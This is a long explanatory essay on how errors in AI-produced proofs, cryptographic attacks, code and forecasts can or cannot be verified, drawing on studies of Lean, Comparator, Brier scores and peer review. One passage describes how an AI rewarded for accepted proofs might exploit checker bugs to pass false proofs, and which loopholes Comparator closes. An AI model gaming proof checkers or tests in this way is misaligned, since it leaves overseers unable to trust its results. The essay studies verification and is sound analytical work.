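A long proof combines thousands of such steps with others that unfold a definition or carry out a calculation. A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, checks every step. The proof may rely on earlier theorems, which the kernel has also checked, and ultimately rests on three standard axioms. People seldom write every step themselves and instead let automated tools or AI models produce the proof. The kernel checks it the same way regardless of who or what wrote it.

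*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes an error that this process removed. (An Erdős problem is one posed by the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős.) ChatGPT had drafted a proof that needed a rule assigning a different pair to each element of a set, but its rule gave some elements the same pair. The researchers noticed the error only after Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from Harmonic, had finished a Lean version of the proof. This puzzled them, because Lean should have rejected the faulty step. When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the rule with one that works.

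### A false proof that passed

The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. According to De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July 2026. The conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The "disproof" relied on a mistake in how the kernel handled one kind of definition.

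The release notes from Lean (2026) say that the bug could make the kernel accept any theorem. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Kumar exploited an unrelated bug in it, so the false proof passed both checkers. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants have had such bugs too.

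An honest mistake is very unlikely to hit unrelated bugs in two checkers at once. The danger is greater when someone is trying to get a bad proof past the checker, as an AI system might if its training rewards accepted proofs. Lean's developers maintain a tool for this called Comparator, which Adamczewski and Bloom used in *FrontierMath Erdős* to grade AI systems on open problems. Comparator checks that a submission proves exactly the statement in a trusted copy, with the same definitions and no extra axioms, and then replays the whole proof through the kernel. A submission therefore can't pass by redefining a term to make the statement trivial, or by filling a gap with Lean's placeholder, *sorry*. But users still have to trust the kernel, and Kumar's bug could be exploited even with Comparator.

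### Three points with the same image

Some errors can be proved without a proof assistant, because a counterexample is enough to show that a claim is false. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The *Jacobian determinant* of such a map describes how it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be reversed within a small region around any point. The conjecture says that if the determinant is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

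In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao sets it out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog. The map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand. At the second point, xy is −3/2, so both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are −1/2. The three numbers are then

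−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4,

−3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0,

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The determinant takes longer to work out by hand, but a computer algebra program can compute it immediately. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked the example with the proof assistant Isabelle (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. As Tao explains, the determinant of a map of this degree could have terms up to degree 18. More than 1,300 coefficients have to cancel at once, while each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search would therefore have been very unlikely to find the map.

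The counterexample also shows that any supposed proof of the conjecture in three or more dimensions contains an error, without anyone having to read the proof. Like a lost game, it doesn't show where the error is. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions, where the failure to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

### An exponent of exactly 9/4

A single example cannot prove a claim about every possible method. The usual way to multiply two matrices, or tables of numbers, with n rows and n columns takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81. The *exponent of matrix multiplication* is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. By 2024 mathematicians had shown that it is at most about 2.371, and many expected it to be 2.

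*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI settled the exponent of matrix multiplication with two AI-generated proofs. The proof of 2 October shows that methods can reach an exponent of 9/4. Several researchers have since proved this independently, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm.

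The proof of 24 November shows that no method can beat 9/4, including methods nobody has thought of. If a method did, applying it repeatedly would compress a network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. Eventually the network would be smaller than the minimum size established by a separate argument, so the method cannot exist.

OpenAI formalised the result in Lean. Go Check Yourself, an independent group, reports in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) that it rebuilt the formalisation's 592 modules and replayed 95,910 declarations in two checkers.

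The formal statement is slightly narrower than the theorem in OpenAI's paper because it covers only methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the paper also allows division. Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division does not change the exponent over infinite fields (number systems such as the fractions). But the formal check does not cover the minimum number of multiplications and divisions that the paper gives for every size of matrix.

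Formalisation matters because AI-generated papers can contain ordinary slips. Maier notes that in October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers after someone found a sign error. OpenAI had not formalised any of them. By contrast, the model had formalised the argument for every result in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August.

### Attacks that run and attacks on paper

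In cryptography, a working attack is checkable proof that a scheme is insecure. In a digital signature scheme, the user signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. To test an attack, someone generates a new pair of keys and gives the attack only the public one. If it returns a secret key that produces valid signatures on new messages, the attack works, and the tester does not have to understand why.

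HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that can withstand quantum computers. Its designers included researchers in the Netherlands, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a better attack in about 60 hours. The attack uses a previously unexploited symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. For the small version, HAWK-256, it reduces the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

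Anthropic's code should recover a HAWK-256 key in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attack also weakens the larger versions of HAWK, but it is still far too slow to run on them, so the evidence there is a mathematical argument that experts have to check.

The model also found a way to speed up the best attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800, but this result was harder to verify. The weakened form has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. The attack still requires the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run it. The model took a week to find it, and two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, took almost a month to become confident it was correct. Anthropic was much surer of an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of another cipher, LEA, because that attack recovers a randomly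 chosen key in under an hour on a desktop computer.

### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not match what its author meant. In November 2025, Nguyễn announced on a Lean forum that the AI Aristotle had solved problem 124 on a list of Erdős's problems (*Erdos 124 AI Solution*, 2025). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first needed to check the formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that Aristotle had proved a weaker version than Erdős intended, and that nobody had noticed the difference until the proof turned out to be trivial. The formal version of problem 480 mistakenly had m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

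*Formal Conjectures* (2026) distinguishes such slips in translation from cases where the original problem was vague or did not say what its author meant. For example, the listing for Problem 75 faithfully copied one of Erdős's papers, but Erdős had misstated the problem there.

Correct proofs of the wrong statement can outnumber proofs of the intended one. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system on 700 Erdős problems and had mathematicians grade 200 of its most promising answers. They found 137 answers wrong and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 addressed the intended problem. The other 50 mostly relied on a flawed statement or a different reading of a technical term. The proofs were in ordinary language, but the researchers note that formal verification would not have caught these mismatches, since a checker would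 accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

Mistakes can also make a statement too strong. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise statistical learning theory, describes three false statements that survived several rounds of AI review. The AI agent kept failing to complete the proofs and proposed larger and larger rewrites, until people found counterexamples to the statements. Repeated failure gives people a reason to recheck a statement, whereas the only warning that a statement is too weak is that its proof may be suspiciously easy. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* make use of this by periodically running AI systems on their statements and revising those that turn out to be wrong.

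### Code that passes its tests

Suppose a programmer writes a function that calls a year a leap year whenever it is divisible by 4, and tests it on 2023, 2024 and 2000. It passes all three tests but is wrong about 1900, which was not a leap year. That input proves the error. Testing every year from 1 to 9999 would reveal any error in that range, much as a tablebase does for an ending. But a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, so testers can try only a tiny share.

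AI-written code often has errors in the parts that tests don't cover. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, grades an AI system's code changes by running tests on them. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a stronger set of tests for the same problems and examines 100 changes that passed the original tests but failed the new ones. Of these, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

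Tests can also reject correct code. The researchers themselves counted 53 of the 500 problems whose new tests were too strict because they required details of the official solution. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined 90 AI-written changes to Django, a web framework. The two sets of tests together marked 60 as wrong and 30 as correct, but a check by hand reversed 11 of these verdicts. Eight changes marked as wrong were acceptable, and seven of these had failed because a test required something the problem did not ask for, such as the wording of a message. Three changes marked as correct failed on an input that no test had tried.

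*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) examined AI versions of 212 changes to open-source projects, comparing each with the human version and tracing what it did on relevant inputs. GPT-4o passed 124 test suites, the most of the three models, but some of the code that passed did not fix the bug or add the feature. Newer models write better code, but their code, like human code, can still pass a test suite without doing what it should.

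A software project may turn down a fix even when the code is correct. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examines 8,106 fixes that five AI coding agents submitted to software projects. The projects accepted many of them but closed or left open a substantial fraction. Some of these had failed tests or were incomplete, while others had timing or workflow problems.

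Programmers can cover the inputs that tests miss by writing down exactly what a program must do and proving that it does so for every input. But this specification can be wrong or incomplete, just like the formal statement of a theorem.

### The better proof nobody looked for

A tablebase shows both the error and the better move, but a proof checker only checks whether a given proof is valid. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Aristotle finished a Lean proof on 6 January 2026. The same day, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on that proof to simplify it, which produced a new proof. Lean accepts both, but its check of the first did not show that a simpler one existed.

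In principle, a computer could find the shortest proof by trying every string of symbols up to a given length and checking each one with the kernel. A chess player chooses from a few dozen moves, but with 100 symbols there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 50, and most proofs are much longer.

A whole field can miss a better approach without anyone publishing a false statement. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that an amateur named Price used ChatGPT to solve an Erdős problem about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Tao told the magazine that the people who had studied the problem "just collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". There was no evidence of that wrong turn until someone found the solution.

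AI systems miss options in the same way. In its early runs on AES, Claude reported finding nothing because "there's nothing easy to find". It found the improved attack only after a researcher pressed it to look for new ideas. In work on HAWK, one AI agent rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. If both had rejected it, the researcher would probably have received only a plausible report of a dead end.

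Even a fair test of an AI system's ability to find proofs can't show how many proofs the system missed. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five systems 68 open Erdős problems and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. Nobody knows how many of the failures were oversights, because nobody knows which problems have a proof that can be found within that budget. A few might be neither provable nor disprovable from Lean's axioms. By contrast, researchers who tested Leela on chess endings knew in advance which positions were won.

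Matrix multiplication is a rare case in which mathematicians can say more. The researchers who had lowered the exponent to 2.371 were right about what their methods achieved. The October proof showed that they had missed a better method, and the November proof showed that no method has an exponent below 9/4. These proofs cover only the exponent. Another method with the same exponent might need half as many operations on matrices of practical size, and no theorem establishes whether the exponent was the best question to work on.

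### From solved positions to software

The four domains can be ranked by how much of an error someone can prove:

| Domain | What proves an answer wrong | What proves that a better option existed |
|---|---|---|
| Games, solved positions | The values before and after the move | The same table, which also lists the better moves |
| Games, other positions | A forced loss from a position known not to be lost | The same proof, though it may not name the better move |
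| Mathematics | A counterexample or a proof of the opposite | A better proof or method, once someone finds it |
| Cryptography | An attack that runs | A stronger attack, once someone finds it |
| Code | An input on which the program breaks an agreed requirement | A better program, once someone writes it |

Errors are harder to prove in mathematics than in games because mathematicians have no complete list of proofs to choose from. They are easier to prove in mathematics than in cryptography because a checker can confirm a true theorem as well as reject a faulty proof. For a cryptographic scheme such as HAWK, people rely on experts failing to find an attack, and some attacks would take too much computation to run even if they are correct.

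Code comes last because people often disagree about what a program was supposed to do, as the reversed verdicts on the Django changes show. A small program with a complete formal specification would rank alongside mathematics, but most software doesn't have one.

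## Outcomes that come late, once or never

A mathematician can check a proof as soon as it exists, but nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known. Even then, the outcome may not show whether the forecast was wrong.

### What one event can show

Suppose an AI adviser forecasts a 70% chance that regulators will approve a merger, and they block it. Their decision does not prove the forecast wrong, because an event with a true probability of 70% fails to happen three times in ten. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

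The outcome is still some evidence. If a rival adviser had put the chance of approval at 40%, the rival gave the block a probability of 60%, twice the first adviser's 30%, so the block doubles the odds in the rival's favour. A board that started with odds of ten to one in favour of the first adviser should still favour that adviser by five to one.

Many forecasts together can prove more. If the adviser gives each of 100 independent events a 70% chance, about 70 should happen, usually between 61 and 79. If only 50 happen, the forecasts were almost certainly too high on average, because correct forecasts would produce such a result less than once in 10,000 times. The count does not show which forecasts were too high.

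### Scoring many forecasts

A forecaster can pass this test without being much use. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day will be right about the frequency and tell people nothing about tomorrow. The *Brier score*, a standard measure of accuracy, takes both qualities into account. For a forecast q it is

(q − X)²,

where X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Forecasters average it over many questions, and lower is better. A perfect record scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. (Some authors double the score or reverse its sign.)

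If the true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term comes from chance, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the forecaster's own error. It is zero when q equals p, so forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe.

Suppose a second forecaster in the rainy town gives an 80% chance of rain on half the days and a 20% chance on the other half, and it rains on 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. This forecaster's average score is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the first forecaster. Both forecasters' probabilities match how often it rains, but the second also separates days when rain is likely from days when it is unlikely.

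### How many questions it takes

Suppose two forecasters predict five independent events, each with a true probability of 70%. Forecaster A answers 70% for each event, and forecaster B answers 90%.

| Events that happen | Chance | A's average score | B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 36% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 31% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.41 | 0.65 |
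| 0 | 0.2% | 0.49 | 0.81 |

A wins only 47% of the time, although B is off by 20 percentage points on every question. With 100 such events, B would win about 1% of the time.

Smaller errors take longer to show. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers a forecaster who is off by 10 percentage points on events with a true probability of 50%. This forecaster has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

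In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so a critic can only compare two forecasters with each other. If they give an event probabilities q and r, their scores differ by

(q − X)² − (r − X)² = (q − r)(q + r − 2X).

Only X is random, and its standard deviation is at most 1/2, so the standard deviation of the difference is at most |q − r|. Over N independent questions, the average difference has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N, where δ is the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the two forecasts. A lead of more than twice that is unlikely to be luck. If the forecasts typically differ by 0.1, a convincing lead is 0.02 over 100 questions or 0.005 over 1,600. MacKay won a tournament for forecasting the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002, and attributes the win to luck.

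*Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, an article in the journal of the forecasting website Metaculus, reports a similar result from a simulation. Over 100 questions, a perfect forecaster's advantage over a noticeably worse one was statistically significant less than half the time. Real questions are often related, as when several depend on the same election, and then even more questions are needed to tell the forecasters apart.

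First place in a large tournament is also weaker evidence of skill than it looks. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors ranging from 0 to 30 points. The winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate, and the best contestants never won. The best all gave nearly the true probabilities and so got nearly the same score, while some of the many less accurate contestants happened to err in the direction of what occurred. The effect was weaker when no contestant was close to the true probabilities. Aldous also notes that the model treats contestants' errors as independent, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to err together.

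### AI forecasters and the best humans

In 2024 expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model on ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions about future events, according to *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024). The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead and projected that AI would catch up around November 2026.

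It happened sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with old results. The newest systems have answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so the institute has to adjust the scores for question difficulty. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

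Metaculus avoids this weakness by having ten professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions in the same season. It picks a team of ten bots by their results on other questions, so the comparison does not reward bots for a lucky run on the shared ones. The latest results come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. On Metaculus's scale, 0 means that the teams did equally well and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

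| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one 93% of the time, but that does not prove they are equal. Metaculus's analysis of the spring season gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap of −4.87 to 2.37, based on 99 questions. Narrowing it to plus or minus one point would take about 1,300 questions, or thirteen such seasons. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

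In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports similar results from another Metaculus contest, in which AI agents held five of the top ten places in August, including first. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

If so, the best systems can no longer be checked against human forecasters, but they can still be checked against outcomes. Outcomes are much more useful for ranking forecasters overall than for finding blind spots. In the spring season, the bots did worse than the professionals on the 9 multiple-choice questions (−5.02) and better on the 21 numerical ones (3.47), but Metaculus gives these differences little weight because there were so few questions. All the questions in that season also had answers by May 2026, so a forecaster's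 record on them may be weak evidence of how accurate its forecasts for 2040 are.

### Hurricanes as the favourable case

Hurricane forecasts can be checked quickly and often. Forecasters update their predictions for a storm every few hours, and within five days they can measure how many nautical miles off each predicted position was. A distance gives more information than a yes or no. The US National Hurricane Center publishes official forecasts, so a critic can compare an AI model with human experts on the same storms.

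In the 2026 season up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, and about equalled them on storm strength. These figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, and are reported in Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026). The model also predicted paths better at most time ranges in 2025. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports a benefit of up to an extra day of warning.

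The evidence is thinner for individual storms. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes Hurricane Isaias, which hit the Florida Panhandle in October. Conventional models first predicted landfall in Louisiana, but DeepMind's model predicted the Panhandle from the start. Success on one storm could be luck. Dozens of forecasts for the same storm are far from independent, so the number of storms matters more than the number of forecasts.

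The official forecasts aim for stability as well as accuracy. According to Lowry, the center changes its forecasts gradually and accepts some loss of accuracy, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a prediction that jumps every six hours. For Hurricane Lowell, DeepMind's model had much smaller errors than the official forecast, but its early predictions jumped around more. Some of the official forecast's extra error may therefore result from a deliberate choice rather than a mistake.

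Frequent outcomes can also expose a model's flaws. In 2025 an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storms' paths about as well as DeepMind's, but it badly underestimated their strength, which a simple forecast based on past averages predicted better. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error to about a third in tests on the 2025 storms. They could find the flaw and test the correction because they had measurements of many storms.

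### Contradictions between forecasts

For a question about 2035, a tester can look for contradictions now instead of waiting. In 2023 Fluri and colleagues put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 versions, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They used four rules. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%, and rewording a question must not change the answer. Some quantities can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record, which cannot get slower. Finally, for two events A and B, Bayes' rule requires that

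P(A given B) · P(B) = P(B given A) · P(A).

The table shows how often each model broke the rules by more than a set amount:

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-way quantities | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The set amount is defined differently in each row. In the first row it is a gap of 20 percentage points, and in the last it is a gap of four points between the two products. Random variation was not the main cause of the large differences, since the researchers found less than a fifth as many when they asked the same question four times without rewording it.

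These models are now old, but it still matters whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using ten consistency rules and eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They chose questions whose answers became known after the models' training data ended, so they could also measure accuracy with Brier scores.

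They measured a contradiction by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against it. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a gambler can sell the forecaster a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The researchers' version uses a market whose prices move as people trade. If a forecaster gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, the guaranteed profit is

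−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For 50% and 60% this is about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failure. For 89% and 1% it is about 0.057. Both pairs add up to ten points more or less than 100%, but confusing a 1% chance with an 11% chance is the more serious mistake.

They then calculated how closely each forecaster's contradictions tracked its Brier score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated:

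| Check | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A and B) within its possible range | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A or B) within its possible range | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

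The checks with conditional probabilities tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions, so luck is a less likely explanation. The simplest check, on an event and its opposite, had a correlation with accuracy in the wrong direction on the news questions. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, only a little lower than the combined figures for the checks. Better models tend to do better at everything, so some of the link between consistency and accuracy may have nothing to do with forecasting. The researchers also tested few forecasters and left out those that did worse than always answering 50%.

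A forecaster that always answers 50% passes several of the checks, including the ones on rewording and on an event and its opposite. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. The adjustment made it more consistent on the rules they used for it, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy.

Researchers have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions about events up to 2028. Once the outcomes are known, they can test whether consistency also correlates with accuracy over several years.

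### Outcomes nobody observes

A conditional forecast, such as the chance of a stock market crash if a certain party wins, can never be checked if the party loses. Alexander lists such questions first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. They also matter most for decisions, because choosing between two plans means forecasting what would happen under each. Only one plan will be carried out, so the forecast for the other cannot be checked.

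Bail decisions have the same gap. As Fluri and colleagues point out, once a suspect is jailed, nobody can verify a prediction that the suspect would have reoffended if released. Suppose an AI system assesses 1,000 suspects, and a court follows its advice to release 600 and detain 400. Of those released, 60 commit a crime. Perhaps every detention prevented a crime, or perhaps all 400 people were jailed needlessly. The share of all 1,000 who would offend if released could therefore be anything from 6% to 46%, and assessing a million suspects in the same way would not narrow that range.

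The missing outcomes also make wrongful detentions harder to detect than wrongful releases, which may appear in the news. A wrongful detention leaves no trace in the crime figures, so a system that detains too many people can look better than a more accurate one.

In medicine, no one can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment. A randomised trial can estimate this for groups. Suppose 80% of treated patients recover and 60% of untreated ones do. Then at least 20% of patients, and at most 40%, recover only if treated. The upper limit is 40% because the other 60% recover without treatment. But the trial can't identify the patients who need the treatment to recover, so a doctor whose treated patient recovers still does not know whether the treatment was necessary.

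Courts could run a similar trial by releasing a random sample of the suspects whom the system would detain, but few would accept the risk. A consistency check is much easier to run. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, based on their criminal records and personal details. For each suspect, they made up ten variants with a clearly better or worse record. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail to the real suspect but granted it to a variant with a worse record.

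If a worse record is never a reason to release someone, at least one decision in each of these pairs was wrong. Either the model denied bail to someone who should have had it, or it would have released someone who should have been held. The first kind of error never shows up in crime figures. The researchers suspect that the model contradicted itself less here than in forecasting because each case had only a few details, which let it apply a simple rule. But a simple rule can be consistent and still be unjust. For example, a model that denied bail to everyone would pass the test.

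Their other legal test used a smaller language model that predicts whether a case involves a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. These cases have an answer because the European Court of Human Rights has ruled on them, but national courts had heard them first, which shows how much judges can disagree about the right answer. The researchers reworded one fact in each of 500 cases and checked by hand that the meaning stayed the same. When they picked the fact at random, the model rarely changed its verdict, and only when its predicted probability had been close to 50%. When they picked the fact to which the model gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" verdicts changed to "violation", while only 7% changed the other way. Rewording facts only at random would have made the model look very stable.

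### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also affect its own outcome. Suppose a town will strengthen its river bank if a public forecast puts the risk of a flood at 50% or more. With the work done, the risk is 10%, and without it 60%. A forecast of 60% leads the town to act and so turns out too high, while a forecast of 10% leads it to do nothing and turns out too low. No public forecast can be accurate. The forecaster who warns of a 60% risk, and so protects the town, has an expected Brier score of

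0.9 · 0.6² + 0.1 · 0.4² = 0.34,

which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

In other cases, more than one forecast would be accurate. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if a trusted forecaster publishes a low probability of failure, but a 95% chance if the published probability is high enough to make depositors withdraw their money. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would both be accurate and would have the same expected score, although the second would probably ruin the bank. Training a forecaster only for accuracy would not favor the safer forecast.

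Fluri and colleagues call a forecast that remains accurate after publication a *fixed point*, and acknowledge that their checks do not account for questions with more than one. If an AI system answers 5% to one wording of the question about the bank and 95% to another, the check finds a contradiction. But either answer would have been right if the system had published it, so the contradiction does not prove that one of them was a mistake.

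Sealing the forecast until after the event would remove the problem, because nobody could react to it. But then the town would not get the warning in time to strengthen the river bank.

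## Research, strategy and policy: would blind spots stay hidden?

Many decisions cannot be checked with a solver or proof checker, and their outcomes arrive too late to help. A laboratory choosing a research programme, a company choosing a market or a council considering a charge on drivers usually asks experts whether the plan is sound. They would probably do the same if an AI system had proposed the plan. The strength of the experts' answer as evidence depends on how they learned to judge such plans.

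### When expert intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how such intuitions fail, while Klein had studied people whose intuitions work, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have learned those cues through long practice with fast, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under specifiable conditions.

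Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant had a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Infections produce early signs, and a nurse soon finds out which infants fell ill. Stock pickers have no such cues, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would help. In a long study by Philip Tetlock, political experts' long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Where cues are weak, simple mechanical rules often beat experts. In 136 studies comparing such rules with clinicians' judgement, the rules did better in 63 and the clinicians in 8.

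Even plentiful feedback does not help if it is misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands, so he gave them the disease and his predictions must have looked excellent.

Expertise also varies within a single job. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud. Similarly, an AI researcher learns within days whether a change improved a training run, but may wait years to learn whether a neglected line of research would have been better, or never find out. The researcher's opinion of an experiment therefore deserves more trust than their opinion of a research programme. Their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right, because people tend to feel sure when their information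 is consistent, even if it is weak.

### How far reviewers agree

Peer review is the most organised form of expert opinion in science, and two experiments have tested how much its verdicts depend on the reviewers. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave 882 submissions to two independent committees each. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of them, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A smaller experiment at the 2014 conference gave similar results, with disagreement on 43 of 166 papers.

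If every paper has a right decision, exactly one committee is wrong whenever the two disagree. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 23%, an average of at least 11.5%. The true average could be much higher, because a paper that both committees misjudge counts as agreement. It could also be lower, because some papers have no clear right decision. When Beygelzimer and colleagues stopped counting disagreements over papers that a committee had marked as borderline, the disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16%.

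The committees agreed least about the best work. One committee chose 29 of the papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Choosing at random would have produced an overlap of about one. Reviewers seem better at filtering out weak papers than at picking the strongest, which makes them poorly suited to detecting missed options. A reviewer who can tell that a plan is adequate may not recognise that another plan is much better.

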